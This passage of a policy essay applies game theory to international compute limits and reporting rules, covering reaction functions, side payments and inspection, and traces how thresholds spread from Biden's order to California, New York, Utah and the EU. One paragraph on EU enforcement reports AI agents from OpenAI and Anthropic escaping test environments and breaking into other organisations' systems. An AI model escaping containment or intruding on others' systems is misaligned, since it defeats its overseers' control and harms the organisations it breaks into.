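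A trigger solves this by taking the decision away from the leader. The leader's limit could lapse by law once a named body certifies that the other side has allowed a run above the threshold. A compute count suits this purpose because the body can check it without judging whether a model is dangerous. But a false alarm would end an agreement that both sides were keeping, and each would lose 10 when c is 10. A temporary suspension would do less damage than a permanent lapse, though it would also deter less.

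### When strictness is a matter of degree

So far we have treated each country as either keeping a limit or breaking it. Real rules also differ in their thresholds and in how much is required above them. Let s be the strictness of a jurisdiction's own rule, on a scale with no particular unit, r the strictness of its rival's, and S the sum of the two. A reaction function gives the s that the jurisdiction would choose in response to each r. The two rules are strategic substitutes if this function slopes downwards, meaning that a stricter rule abroad makes a laxer one at home more attractive, and strategic complements if it slopes upwards. The numbers in the two models below are illustrations, not estimates.

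**Substitutes.** Suppose that each jurisdiction's payoff is

12S − S²/2 − s²/2

The first two terms are the shared benefit of strictness, which grows more slowly as S rises. The last is the cost of the jurisdiction's own rule. A little more strictness adds 12 − S to the benefit and s to the cost, so the jurisdiction stops where the two are equal. Replacing S with s + r and solving for s gives the reaction function:

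s = 6 − r/2

The jurisdiction reduces its own amount by half a unit for every unit its rival adds. If they choose simultaneously, both choose 4, so S is 8.

If one of them leads, it knows that the follower will choose 6 − s/2, so total strictness will be 6 + s/2, and each unit the leader adds raises the total by only half a unit. Substituting this total into the leader's payoff and setting the derivative to zero gives 3 − 1.25s = 0, or s = 2.4. The follower replies with 4.8. The leader uses its position to commit to doing little, and the follower makes up only part of the difference, so total strictness falls from 8 to 7.2.

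**Complements.** Now suppose that the payoff is

4S − s²/2 − (s − r)²/2

Here each unit of strictness is worth the same however many there are, and the last term is a cost that both jurisdictions bear when their rules differ. The jurisdiction stops where 4 − s − (s − r) = 0, which gives:

s = 2 + r/2

Simultaneous choice again gives 4 and 4. But a leader that chooses s can now expect the follower to add half a unit for every unit the leader chooses, so the total will be 2 + 1.5s. The leader's best choice satisfies 7 − 1.25s = 0, so s is 5.6. The follower then chooses 4.8, and both are better off than under simultaneous choice.

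| | Strictness (leader, follower) | Total | Payoffs (leader, follower) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Substitutes, simultaneous** | 4, 4 | 8 | 56, 56 |
| **Substitutes, one leads** | 2.4, 4.8 | 7.2 | 57.6, 48.96 |
| **Complements, simultaneous** | 4, 4 | 8 | 24, 24 |
| **Complements, one leads** | 5.6, 4.8 | 10.4 | 25.6, 29.76 |

With substitutes, both jurisdictions want to commit first, since the leader gains at the follower's expense. With complements, each would rather lead than have both choose at once, but would prefer to follow, so they may spend years waiting for each other.

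The complements model generously assumes that the laxer jurisdiction also suffers from the gap. That is reasonable if the cost comes from incompatible paperwork, but doubtful if it comes from lost business, because the laxer jurisdiction may gain that business. If only the stricter side suffered from the gap, the follower would choose 4 in reply to any leader at 4 or above, and the leader would have no reason to go beyond 4. Fear of losing companies can therefore lead a strict jurisdiction to loosen its rules without ever leading a lax one to tighten them.

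### What economists found about going first

Varian (1994), in *Sequential Contributions to Public Goods*, gives the general version of the pessimistic result. A leader and then a follower decide how much to contribute to something that benefits both, and each knows what the other wants. In his simplest model, a person's benefit depends only on the total, and every unit contributed costs the same. The follower tops up the total to the amount they would have provided alone, or gives nothing if the leader has already given that much.

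If the two people choose simultaneously, the one who values the good more provides all of it. Suppose this keener person would provide 10 alone and the other would provide 8. If the keener person can commit first, they may give nothing, knowing that the other will then provide 8, so the total falls from 10 to 8. With a logarithmic benefit, which Varian uses as an example, the keener person prefers to do this unless they value the good more than about 2.7 times as much as the other does. If the less keen person commits first, they give nothing and the keener person provides 10, the same total as under simultaneous choice.

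Varian also shows that, for a much wider range of preferences, the total is never higher when people choose in sequence than when they choose at the same time, provided that they would want more of both the shared good and their private consumption if they were richer. If the two could bid for the right to go first, the less keen one would bid more. He therefore advises letting the less keen party lead. The running example suggested the same order for a different reason. There, the less keen leader binds itself to the limit, whereas in Varian's model it does nothing and leaves the work to the other party.

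Laboratory experiments support part of this. *Sequential versus Simultaneous Contributions to Public Goods* reports that total contributions were lower when people chose in sequence rather than simultaneously. But followers sometimes punished a stingy leader by giving less than was in their own interest, so leaders gave more than the theory predicts and gained no advantage from going first. In *Endogenous Move Structure and Voluntary Provision of Public Goods* (2010), participants could choose when to contribute, and they avoided the harmful order, in which the keener person commits first to a low amount. A state that locked in a lax rule and told others to make up the difference would probably also meet some resentment, though governments may be less easily offended than students in a laboratory.

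Varian's leader acts only in its own interest, whereas Hoel (1991), in *Global environmental problems*, asked what happens when a country does more than its self-interest requires. Brandt (2003), in *Unilateral actions*, sets out the model, in which two countries benefit from total emission cuts and each pays for its own. One country also places an extra value on cutting its own emissions, for reasons outside the ordinary costs and benefits, and doesn't choose this value strategically. The other has a downward-sloping reaction function, meaning that it cuts less when the first cuts more. Total emissions fall by less than the first country's extra cut or, at worst, rise.

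In the substitutes model, if one jurisdiction raises its strictness from 4 to 6 on principle, the other lowers its own from 4 to 3, so total strictness rises by 1 instead of 2. The first jurisdiction's payoff falls from 56 to 49.5, while the other's rises from 56 to 63.

Judging by those numbers, setting a good example before a negotiation can also backfire. The two jurisdictions would do best together if each chose 4.8, for a payoff of 57.6 each. A jurisdiction that gets 56 without a deal would gain by accepting this, but one that already gets 63 because its neighbour went ahead alone would lose. Tirole describes the reverse tactic in climate talks as a "brinkmanship effect", in which a region pollutes more beforehand so that the other has more to lose if the talks fail. A government that expects to negotiate over a training-run limit therefore has a reason to hold back its strictest measures,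 or at least to make them conditional.

### Leading by revealing something

In Varian's basic model and in Hoel's, the follower learns from the leader only how much is left to do. Brandt changes this by assuming that the costs of cutting emissions are similar across countries and that one country can find out what they are. If that country learns that the costs are low, it can show this by acting, and other countries may then do more. Brandt (2013) makes a similar argument about damage: a costly unilateral cut can be credible evidence that the leader has found that the problem is serious. Potters et al. (2005) study charitable giving where one donor knows how good the charity is, and predict that uninformed donors will copy the informed one.

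Greaker and colleagues' article contains a small model of this that applies easily to compute rules. Suppose that a rule costs a country either 4 or 10, and nobody knows which. Each country gets a shared benefit of 8 if both adopt the rule, or 4 if only one does. A country that adopts it also gets a private benefit of 1, such as useful filings. The second country thinks low and high costs are equally likely, so it expects a cost of 7 and won't adopt the rule alone for a benefit of 5. If it sees the first country comply at low cost and becomes 90% confident that the cost is low, it expects a cost of 4.6, less than the 5 it would gain by joining, and adopts the rule. A first country that puts the chance of low cost at 60% expects to gain 1 overall from going first, because the other will probably follow.

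The example works only because the low cost of 4 is below 5, the benefit of adopting the rule alone. Greaker and colleagues doubt that climate policy meets this condition yet. Reporting rules probably do, because they cost little for the companies that can afford frontier training runs. A ban on the largest runs probably does not, and a country that imposed one would show others its cost mainly by bearing that cost.

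Brandt also warns that the country that goes first is likely to be the one with the highest expectations of how others will respond, so it has probably overestimated their response. A government planning to go first should check its forecast against that of someone who isn't already convinced.

### Which of these games compute rules resemble

No one appears to have estimated a reaction function for compute rules, so the direction has to be inferred from how the rules work.

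For a training-run limit, the most important feature is probably how danger grows with the number of large projects. If a second project adds no danger to the first, as in the RAND model, a country gains much more from restraint when the other country is restrained too, so the limits are complements. If the second project adds as much danger as the first, a country gains the same from keeping the limit whatever the other does. If the second adds more, for example because one accident is manageable but two at once are not, the limits are substitutes.

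Relocation and the chip market reduce what a country can achieve by committing first. Schwerhoff and colleagues describe how a country that burns less fossil fuel lowers the world price, so that others burn more. In their formula, the others offset the whole cut if supply doesn't respond to price at all. This is worrying for compute because new chip factories take years to build, so supply responds slowly to price. Chips that a limit made less useful in one country would tend to go to another. The effect should be weaker than for fuel, because a limit on large training runs leaves companies free to use the same chips for smaller models or inference, and export controls could block some of the sales.

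Reporting rules look more like complements. A company that already reports in one jurisdiction can comply with a similar rule elsewhere at little extra cost, and a second legislature can copy a text that works. The value of a common format is another reason to follow. The main reason against is that a government may see no need for its own law if it can read what its neighbour makes companies publish.

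This suggests that a government can usually commit first and unconditionally to reporting rules, because the filings are useful to it even if nobody follows. But it should make its commitment to a limit conditional unless it has good reason to think its rival is already worried enough to follow.

Some governments would also be more persuasive leaders than others. Schwerhoff and colleagues conclude that a climate leader has most influence if it is good at producing useful knowledge, is credible abroad and has an economy similar to those of the largest emitters. Greaker and colleagues worry that the Nordic countries may be "too special" to change anyone's view of the costs. By the same reasoning, even a strict training-run limit would show almost nothing about the costs of compliance if the country adopting it had no frontier developers. If a jurisdiction with several of them adopted the limit,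 its rivals could measure what it gave up.

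## How compute thresholds have spread from one jurisdiction to another

If going first influences other governments, the effect should be visible in the compute thresholds they have set since October 2023. Two legislatures can easily pick the same threshold by chance, because legislators write thresholds as powers of ten and only three or four of those are plausible for frontier models. Shared wording, shared secondary figures such as reporting deadlines, and statements by the people who wrote the bills are better evidence of copying than a shared threshold.

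### From a federal order to state laws

President Biden's executive order came first and set a reporting threshold of 10^26 operations. About six weeks later, EU negotiators provisionally agreed on the AI Act, with a threshold of 10^25. According to *Comparative Global AI Regulation* (Chun, Schroeder de Witt and Elkins, 2024), this was reportedly a compromise between the European Parliament and the Commission, one of which wanted 10^24 and the other 10^26. The higher figure matches the American one, which may be a coincidence, but the EU seems to have reached its own number by internal bargaining.

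California followed the federal order with SB 1047, which state senator Scott Wiener introduced in February 2024. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024) gives the bill's threshold as 10^26 "integer or floating-point operations". The Carnegie Endowment (2024) described the bill's compute thresholds as "adapted from the federal executive order", and the legal blog Inside Global Tech also traced some of its concepts to the order. But the bill would have gone well beyond reporting, for example by requiring developers to build in a way to shut a model down. Governor Newsom vetoed it because of objections from the tech industry, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'*.

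According to his California State Senate page, Wiener wanted a state law because Congress was "paralyzed" and the future of Biden's order was in doubt. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. That September, California passed Wiener's milder SB 53, which kept the 10^26 threshold from the revoked order. Late amendments had softened the bill further. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, they raised the revenue level that defines a large developer from $100 million to $500 million and removed independent audits that would have started in 2030.

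The best evidence of copying comes from New York. After its legislature passed a stricter bill, Governor Hochul opened negotiations with a text that copied California's SB 53 almost word for word, according to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025). Legislators then won back a few stronger provisions. Hochul said the law "builds on California's recently adopted framework" and creates "a unified benchmark", as Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* (2025) reports. The amended version she signed in March 2026 still follows California's law closely, though Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) notes a few important differences.

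Hochul first signed the act in December 2025, shortly before California's law took effect on 1 January, so New York followed California before anyone could see what compliance would cost. New York could learn only that another governor had been willing to sign this wording after AI developers had obtained changes to it. Some of the similarity between the laws may also come from lobbying by the few companies that care about both, rather than from California's example.

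Utah's HB 286 came next. It had the same 10^26 threshold as California's law, $500 million revenue level for the heaviest duties and 15-day deadline for reporting incidents, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Three matches are probably not a coincidence. The White House wrote to the state senate's majority leader in February 2026 that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill, which died in the senate. Its Republican author, Doug Fiefia, plans to bring it back in the coming session, Keith reports.

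### Federal attempts to stop the spread

The letter to Utah was part of a wider effort to stop states from regulating AI. Congress can pre-empt state laws, meaning override them with a federal law on the same subject, but in July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. In December, President Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which cut off some federal broadband money to states with "onerous" AI laws and set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court, according to Broadband Breakfast.

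An executive order can't repeal a state law, but pressure may still lead a state to weaken one. Colorado's 2024 AI Act concerned discrimination, not compute. The Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI sued over it, and the state replaced it with a weaker law in May 2026 before any court had ruled, according to Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). California and New York have kept their compute rules so far.

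Congress has moved towards the states' position. A House draft by Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, would have overridden state laws for three years, as Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported in June. Their FRONTIER Act, with its 10^26 threshold, followed in July and would have barred states from adding duties on risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. In November Trahan proposed overriding only state laws weaker than the federal rules. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, say she may go ahead without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes. Democrats won both chambers in the midterm elections, which improves her chances, but Congress had not passed a law by the start of December.

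If Congress passes a federal minimum standard, the threshold from Biden's order will return to federal law, this time for the whole country. States that never wanted a compute rule would have one because Congress imposed it, rather than because they followed California.

### The case for a Brussels effect

The "Brussels effect" is the EU's influence on rules outside its borders. It can work through companies, which adopt the EU's standard everywhere because running several versions of a product costs more, or through governments that copy EU law. Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold give Apple's worldwide switch to USB-C chargers as an example of the first. For the second, Chun and colleagues cite the Philippines, which they say took the right to be forgotten from the EU's data protection regulation. But a resemblance between two laws doesn't prove EU influence. The Philippine law they name dates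 from 2012 and the regulation from 2016, so any borrowing must have come from earlier European law or happened later.

Compute thresholds show little sign of governments copying the EU. None of the American laws and bills described above uses 10^25.

Influence through companies is harder to rule out, because it wouldn't appear in any statute. A developer that tests a model for the European market has also tested the model it sells in California. California's threshold of 10^26 operations is higher than the EU's 10^25, so a company covered by California's law already has the EU's duties if it sells the same model in Europe. The AI Act may therefore have made the American laws cheaper to comply with and easier to pass. This is an inference from the thresholds, and only the companies know how much of their testing they do because of the EU.

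The effect also depends on whether companies expect the EU to enforce its rules, and serious enforcement has only just begun. In November, after its first requests for information, the EU's AI Office sent further questions to OpenAI and Anthropic, whose AI agents had escaped from test environments and broken into other organisations' systems. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, admitted that Brussels had learned of some cases from the press, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026).

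On 4 December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. A spokesperson would confirm only the requests for information. The case could test how far the EU's rules reach, because the AI Act has exemptions for research. Bloomberg's sources said the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. If the Commission establishes that, the Act will affect how American companies work in their own laboratories.

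The EU is also trying to spread its rules directly rather than relying on companies to do so. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) relays a Financial Times report that Brussels has renewed its push for a global AI pact, hoping that the midterms have weakened Trump's opposition. By contrast, Abiri describes how the Trump administration has pressed allies to deregulate.

### Why Lancieri and colleagues expect fragmentation

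Lancieri and colleagues doubt that the Brussels effect will work for AI, and they use a game between governments and companies to explain why. The game starts inside one jurisdiction, where the government decides whether to regulate and companies then comply or evade. If they evade, the government either tolerates it or steps up enforcement, for example by applying its law to conduct abroad. Finally, companies can leave the market. The four possible local outcomes are no regulation, compliance, partial evasion and withdrawal.

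They don't put numbers on the game, but it can be solved backwards like the ones above. Suppose European sales are worth 10 to a company and compliance costs 3. If the company evades and the regulator acts, it pays a fine of 5 and has to comply anyway. Complying at once leaves it with 7. Evading leaves it with 10 if the regulator does nothing and 2 if the regulator acts, so it should comply if it thinks the chance of enforcement is above 37.5%. If compliance cost more than 10, the company would leave the European market rather than comply. The Commission couldn't fine model providers before August 2026, so their behaviour before then is weak evidence of what they will do now.

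Governments compete for investment, and companies play them off against one another. Lancieri and colleagues describe four possible outcomes. The last column gives a judgement of how the compute rules compare with each outcome.

| Global outcome | What happens | Compute rules so far |
|---|---|---|
| **Multiple local regimes** | Countries regulate separately and tolerate some evasion, and companies still operate across borders | Closest match: the EU's and California's rules differ, but the same companies sell under both |
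| **Harmonisation** | Governments bring their rules together by treaty, mutual recognition or joint rulemaking | Only among US states, by copying |
| **Unilateral imposition** | One large market regulates early and strictly, and companies apply its standard worldwide | Not visible in the thresholds, but possible in how companies test models |
| **Global fragmentation** | Countries insist on fully separate rules, and companies build separate products or leave | No sign of it yet |

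Lancieri and colleagues predict "strategic fragmentation", which lies between the first outcome and the last. They expect governments to insist on their own rules where the stakes are highest, including for compute infrastructure, because governments treat AI as a matter of security and industrial policy. But separate rules are expensive because companies lose economies of scale, so groups of allied countries may align their rules where this brings real economic benefits. The abstract of the published article, *AI regulation* (Lancieri, 2025), presents this as a trade-off between the risk that companies exploit gaps between countries' rules and the risk that the market breaks up as each country closes its own gaps.

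The record fits the model's prediction of fragmentation with some cooperation fairly well, with a cluster of American states around one text and the EU on its own. But almost any record would fit, because the model has no payoffs from which to predict how much of each to expect. Later events have also undercut one of the paper's main examples. The paper cites the proposed ten-year ban on state laws as a sign that the United States was turning towards its industry's wishes, but the Senate removed the ban by 99 votes to 1.

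### Have developers moved or held products back?

Lancieri and colleagues report that Meta and Apple delayed or avoided launching their latest AI models in Europe, citing legal uncertainty. That uncertainty could concern privacy or competition law as much as the AI Act, and nothing links the delays to the compute threshold in particular. Companies do sometimes give up a very large market, as Google and Meta did when they left China rather than comply with its censorship laws. But those laws required much more than filing reports.

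Threats to leave are weaker evidence. Abiri cites a 2023 news report in which OpenAI's chief executive said the company might leave the EU if regulation went too far. Three years later, OpenAI still operates in the EU and is answering questions from the AI Office.

None of these accounts describes a developer moving a training run because of a compute rule. Lancieri and colleagues mention a shift of operations to the United States only as a possible effect of looser American rules. Moving a cluster wouldn't have exempted a developer from the EU's market-based duties, so even if no run has moved, we can't infer what would happen under a limit on training runs.

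Abiri argues that the fear of losing business is altogether misplaced, because investment flows towards regulated markets and clear rules reduce uncertainty. He acknowledges that much of the research on regulation and innovation concerns environmental rules. One review he cites found that these rules generally had small effects on competitiveness. This finding is somewhat reassuring about reporting rules, but much less so about a ban on training the most valuable models.

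### Whether the rules are substitutes or complements

Among the American states, compute rules look like mild complements, since a law in one state seems to have made similar laws more attractive elsewhere. This can raise or lower standards, because a follower that wants a common text moves its rules closer to the leader's. New York weakened its rules to do so.

By contrast, Wiener's argument for SB 1047 suggests that state and federal rules are substitutes, since he wanted a state rule partly because the federal one might disappear. Both patterns can hold if a state values having the same rule as its neighbours but sees less need for its own when a federal rule already exists.

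Neither description fits the EU well. It kept its threshold the same when Trump revoked the American order, neither raising it nor lowering it to compensate. The French and German push for a higher threshold is what one would expect if the rules were complements, but it didn't change the threshold. Perhaps American and EU rules hardly affect each other at this level of strictness.

All of this is based on a handful of cases, most of them in one country and involving the same companies. The rules in these cases also imposed little burden, so a government had little to lose by copying its neighbour's rules or ignoring them.

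Among these bills, an early version of SB 1047 came closest to a training-run limit. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's April 2024 summary, it would have barred developers from starting to train a covered model while there was still an unreasonable risk that the model could cause critical harm or be used to cause it. By June, the bill instead prohibited using or releasing such a model, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024). The same committee stressed that the bill did not ban AI above a certain compute threshold, but Newsom still vetoed it. No government has yet had a foreign training-run limit to react to.

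## Calculating and drafting a side payment

If a government puts c, the expected harm from a broken limit, at 10, it gains 6 by breaking a training-run limit that its rival keeps. A payment of a little over 6 is sometimes enough to persuade it to comply, but the right sum also depends on whether the payer has bound itself to the limit, how reliably inspectors can detect a breach, and whether the recipient is honest about how much it would lose by complying. A payer that mishandles its own commitment can pay 16 and end up no better off than if it had offered nothing.

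### The surplus and the range of acceptable payments

The standard argument for side payments, which also applied to the bakers, comes from the economist Ronald Coase. If a payment is larger than what one party loses by restraint and smaller than what the other gains from it, both are better off. In the running example with c at 10, two countries that keep the limit get 120 between them, while two that race get 100, so the surplus is 20. A payment can divide that surplus and change what each country wants to do, but it can't make the surplus larger.

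Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2024), in *Computing Optimal Commitments to Strategies and Outcome-Conditional Utility Transfers*, study a leader that commits to an action of its own and also promises money for particular outcomes. Their rule for sizing the promise is simple. Given what the leader has committed to do, take the best payoff the follower could get without the money and subtract what it would get from the action the leader wants. The leader has to pay the difference. For the running example, this gives:

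| Leader commits to | Follower's action | Payment needed | Leader ends with | Follower ends with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Keep the limit** | Keep | 66 − 60 = 6 | 54 | 66 |
| **Keep the limit** | Break | None | 34 | 66 |
| **Break the limit** | Keep | 50 − 34 = 16 | 50 | 50 |
| **Break the limit** | Break | None | 50 | 50 |

The third row shows why payment alone fails. A leader that remains free to break the limit will break it, so the other country needs 16 to hold back while the leader races. The leader gets 66 from racing alone, pays 16 and is left with 50, the same as it would get if both countries raced. Commitment alone fails too, because it leaves the leader with 34. But a leader that binds itself and also pays 6 ends up with 54, which is 4 more than it would get from a race. In Sauerberg and Oesterheld's own example, too, the leader gets a positive payoff only by both committing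 and paying.

A leader that offers its commitment and its money as a package would pay up to 10, because a limit that both sides keep is worth 10 more to it than racing. The range for the payment is therefore 6 to 10. If the leader binds itself first and negotiates afterwards, the range becomes much wider. It would then get only 34 if the follower broke the limit, so it would pay up to 26 to prevent that, and a follower that knows this will ask for far more than 6. The commitment and the payment should therefore be in the same document and take effect together.

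Even with a payment of only 6, the follower gets 16 of the 20 in surplus. A leader that can respond quickly to a breach does better with the conditional promise described earlier, which costs it nothing. Payment is more useful when the response would probably come too late. If there is an 80% chance that AGI arrives before the leader reacts, a follower facing a conditional promise expects 62.8 from breaking the limit and 60 from keeping it. A payment of 2.8 makes up the difference.

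In the cases so far, both countries gain by signing, and the payment only stops one of them from cheating afterwards. A country that is ahead may need compensation to sign at all. Suppose it expects 65 from a race and its rival expects 35, while each would get 60 under the limit. The leading country loses 5 by signing and its rival gains 25, so any net payment between 5 and 25 from the rival makes both better off. Negotiators should calculate this payment separately from the reward for compliance, because better inspection can reduce the reward needed but doesn't compensate a country that loses by signing.

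### When both sides pledge

Two governments can also promise to pay each other. Geffner, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2025), in *Maximizing Social Welfare with Side Payments*, begin with this device, showing that a pair of equal pledges can turn a prisoner's dilemma into a game in which mutual cooperation is an equilibrium. In the running example, let each country pledge to pay the other z if the other keeps the limit. A country's payoffs are then:

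| | Other keeps the limit | Other breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| **Keep the limit** | 60 | 34 + z |
| **Break it** | 66 − z | 50 |

If both countries comply, their pledges cancel out and neither pays. If only one breaks the limit, it owes z to the other and receives nothing.

If z is below 6, each country still does better by breaking the rules, whatever the other does. If z is between 6 and 16, the pledges turn the dilemma into a coordination game with two equilibria, joint compliance and a race. If z is above 16, each country does better by complying, whatever the other does.

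Raising the pledge within the middle range also reduces how much the countries need to trust each other. With a pledge of 10, a country has to be 60% sure that its rival will keep the limit, and with a pledge of 14, only 20% sure. Because compliant countries never pay anything on balance, a large mutual pledge might be easier to get through a legislature than a small one-way payment.

The money would be hard to collect because a country owes it just after breaking the limit and perhaps winning the race, when it has little reason to honour a debt to the loser. Such pledges would be more believable if both countries deposited the money with a third party beforehand.

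### Paying on the word of inspectors

The figures above assume that everyone can see a breach. Suppose instead that inspectors report a breach with probability q if there has been one and with probability f if there hasn't, and that the leader pays z unless they report one. A follower that keeps the limit receives the money with probability 1 − f, and one that breaks it receives the money with probability 1 − q. If the follower gains g from cheating, it prefers to comply when

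z ≥ g/(q − f)

The denominator, q − f, measures how much the inspectors' report depends on what the follower did. If inspectors were as likely to report a breach when the follower complied as when it cheated, q − f would be zero and no payment would work.

The next table uses the running example, where g is 6 and the leader has bound itself to the limit. The false-alarm chance is 0.05 except in the first row, where inspection is perfect. The detection rates are illustrations, not estimates of what inspectors could achieve.

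| Detection chance q | Payment z | Expected cost to the leader | Leader ends with | Follower ends with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1 (no false alarms)** | 6 | 6 | 54 | 66 |
| **0.8** | 8 | 7.6 | 52.4 | 67.6 |
| **0.62** | 10.5 | 10 | 50 | 70 |
| **0.3** | 24 | 22.8 | 37.2 | 82.8 |

The expected cost is slightly below z because a compliant follower loses the payment in 5% of cases. The leader would rather race than spend more than 10, so it can afford the deal only if q is at least 0.62. A leader that put c at 30 would gain 30 from the agreement and could afford it with q as low as 0.24.

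The last column shows that the follower does better as the chance of detection falls to 0.62, because the leader has to pay more to make honesty worthwhile. This could complicate the negotiations, since the follower has a reason to resist inspectors even if it means to comply. The parties could settle inspection rights before they discuss money, or the leader could pay only if the follower accepts both a limit and access for inspectors.

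In *Computing Stackelberg Equilibria of Large General-Sum Games*, Blum, Haghtalab and colleagues (2019) describe a tax credit that rewards American households for buying home batteries only if they also have solar panels. They show that a leader can gain substantially by adding such conditional incentives to its commitment.

**Deposits.** The formula determines how much better off the follower must be after a clean report than after a bad one, but the leader doesn't have to pay all of that difference. At a detection chance of 0.3, the difference must be 24, which could be a payment of 6 plus a deposit of 18 that the follower forfeits if inspectors report a breach. The follower then expects 64.8 whether it complies or cheats, so a slightly larger deposit makes complying the better choice. If the forfeited deposit goes to a third party, the leader ends up with 54.3 instead of 37.2.

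This works only if the leader's commitment depends on the follower signing. If the leader has already bound itself, the follower can refuse the deposit, break the limit and get 66.

The agreement also needs to specify who receives a forfeited deposit. A leader that kept both the withheld payment and the deposit would gain 24 from a false report, so it would have a reason to pressure the inspectors. Geffner and colleagues study a model in which players can promise to destroy money or send it to someone uninvolved, instead of paying each other. They show that such promises are enough to secure any outcome that is strictly better for every player than the starting equilibrium, provided the players build the promises up in small steps. In the running example, each country could agree to forfeit a little more than 6 to an outside fund if it breaks the limit. Joint compliance would then be an equilibrium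 worth 60 to each, and neither country would profit from accusing the other.

### How binding offers can backfire

Varian (1994), in *A Solution to the Problem of Externalities When Agents Are Well-Informed*, gives some grounds for thinking that governments could avoid a bad outcome if each were free to make whatever binding offers it liked. In his "compensation mechanism", the parties first announce rates of payment and then choose their actions knowing those rates. He shows that this leads them to an efficient outcome in a wide variety of problems, including the prisoner's dilemma.

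Suppose one firm's output harms another. Each firm announces how much damage one more unit of output would do. The harmful firm pays a tax at the rate its victim announced, and the victim receives compensation at the rate the harmful firm announced. The harmful firm also pays a small penalty if the two rates differ. If the harmful firm announced a rate above the true damage, the victim would profit from extra harm and would announce a low rate to encourage it. The announcements are therefore stable only when both firms announce the true damage. The authority can run the scheme without knowing the damage, as long as the firms know it.

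In a simpler version for a prisoner's dilemma, each party names what it will pay the other for cooperating. This version doesn't always guarantee success. In the running example, there is one equilibrium in which each country pledges 6 and both comply, and another in which neither pledges anything and both race. A country that pledged alone would have to offer 16 to change its rival's behaviour, and would gain nothing by doing so.

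*Endogenous Games and Mechanisms* (Jackson and Wilkie, 2005) showed that more freedom to make offers can lead to worse outcomes. In its model, before acting, players can promise each other any sums for any combination of actions. The outcome can be inefficient even though the promises are public, binding and free to make, and all players know each other's payoffs.

In one of their examples, A and B can each contribute to a shared project. If both contribute, each gets 2, and if neither does, each gets 0. If only one contributes, the contributor gets −1 and the other gets 4. If each pledges to pay the other 2 for contributing, both contributing becomes an equilibrium. But suppose A replaces that pledge with an offer to pay B slightly more than 1 for each contribution, including A's own. A would then have to give back about half of the 2 that B pledged for A's contribution, so A no longer wants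 to contribute, while B is now willing to contribute alone. A gets almost 3 instead of 2, and the total falls from 4 to 3.

Jackson and Wilkie derive a test from such cases. A player's "solo payoff" is what it could get if only it could make offers. When two players can both make offers, an agreement can hold only if it gives each at least its solo payoff. In the example just described, the solo payoff is 3 and cooperation yields 2, so cooperation fails the test.

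In the running example, if only one country could make offers, it would do best to bind itself and pay 6, which would give it a payoff of 54. Joint compliance gives it 60, so the agreement passes the test. It also passes the stricter version, which accounts for the promises needed to hold an agreement together. But the result depends on how much danger a second project adds, as the next table shows. Each country suffers a harm of 10 if one of them breaks the limit, and the first column gives the harm to each if both do.

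| Harm to each if both break the limit | Price of the rival's restraint | Payoff from paying it and racing alone | Payoff if both keep the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| **10** | 16 | 50 | 60 |
| **20** | 6 | 60 | 60 |
| **24** | 2 | 64 | 60 |

As the second project becomes more dangerous, a country gains less by racing when its rival is racing, so it costs less to pay that country to hold back. In the last row, either country could pay the other 2 to hold back, then race alone and get 64. Each would prefer this to joint compliance, so an agreement to comply wouldn't survive if both were free to make further offers. In this case, two projects do more than twice the harm of one, which is also when limits are strategic substitutes. A government that thinks two racing projects are much worse than one should therefore watch for offers to pay it to stand aside.

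A promise can do damage even if nobody ever has to pay it. Geffner and colleagues give an example based on the game of Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other. The best total, 3, comes from the first driver swerving and the second going straight, which gives them 1 and 2. But suppose the first driver promises to pay the second 20 if that outcome occurs. Swerving is now so expensive for the first driver that they will go straight whatever the second does, so the second has to swerve. The first driver gets 2 and pays nothing, and the second gets 0. Similarly, a government could promise its rival an enormous sum if the government ever accepted a limit, which would look generous but commit the government to refusing.

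Several features of a treaty can prevent these manoeuvres:

- **An exclusivity clause.** Jackson and Wilkie suggest a clause that forbids the parties from making any other contracts with each other, since later unilateral offers could undo what they had agreed.
- **Consent from the recipient.** *Non-cooperative games with preplay negotiations* (2012) describes work by the economists Ellingsen and Paltseva in which players propose contracts that the others can sign or reject. Such a game always has efficient equilibria, according to *Two-player preplay negotiation games with conditional offers* (2013).
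- **A third party that holds the money.** With only two players, either can cancel the other's promise by promising to hand back the same sum. Jackson and Wilkie show that adding a neutral party to hold deposits makes this too expensive. An efficient outcome then becomes achievable as long as neither player does worse than in some equilibrium of the original game.

It is less clear whether making offers in turn would help. Jackson and Wilkie argue that timing is largely unimportant if each side can answer the other's offers. *Alternate contracts for side payments* reports that alternating offers preserve more efficiency than simultaneous ones, though only efficiency "of a certain type". A negotiator would be unwise to rely on the order of offers for protection when an exclusivity clause is available.

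### A vote to cancel, or promises in small steps

Geffner and colleagues propose two procedures that keep the benefits of side payments while limiting the scope for abuse. They illustrate the problem with a joint project worth 10 to one player and −3 to the other. If neither takes part, both get 0, and if only one does, both lose 2. The second player will not take part without a payment, but if the first can offer any amount, the second could end up worse off than before. With a payment of only 1, the second player gets −2 from the project, the same as from staying out once the first has joined. Joint participation is therefore an equilibrium, even though the second player would have preferred no project.

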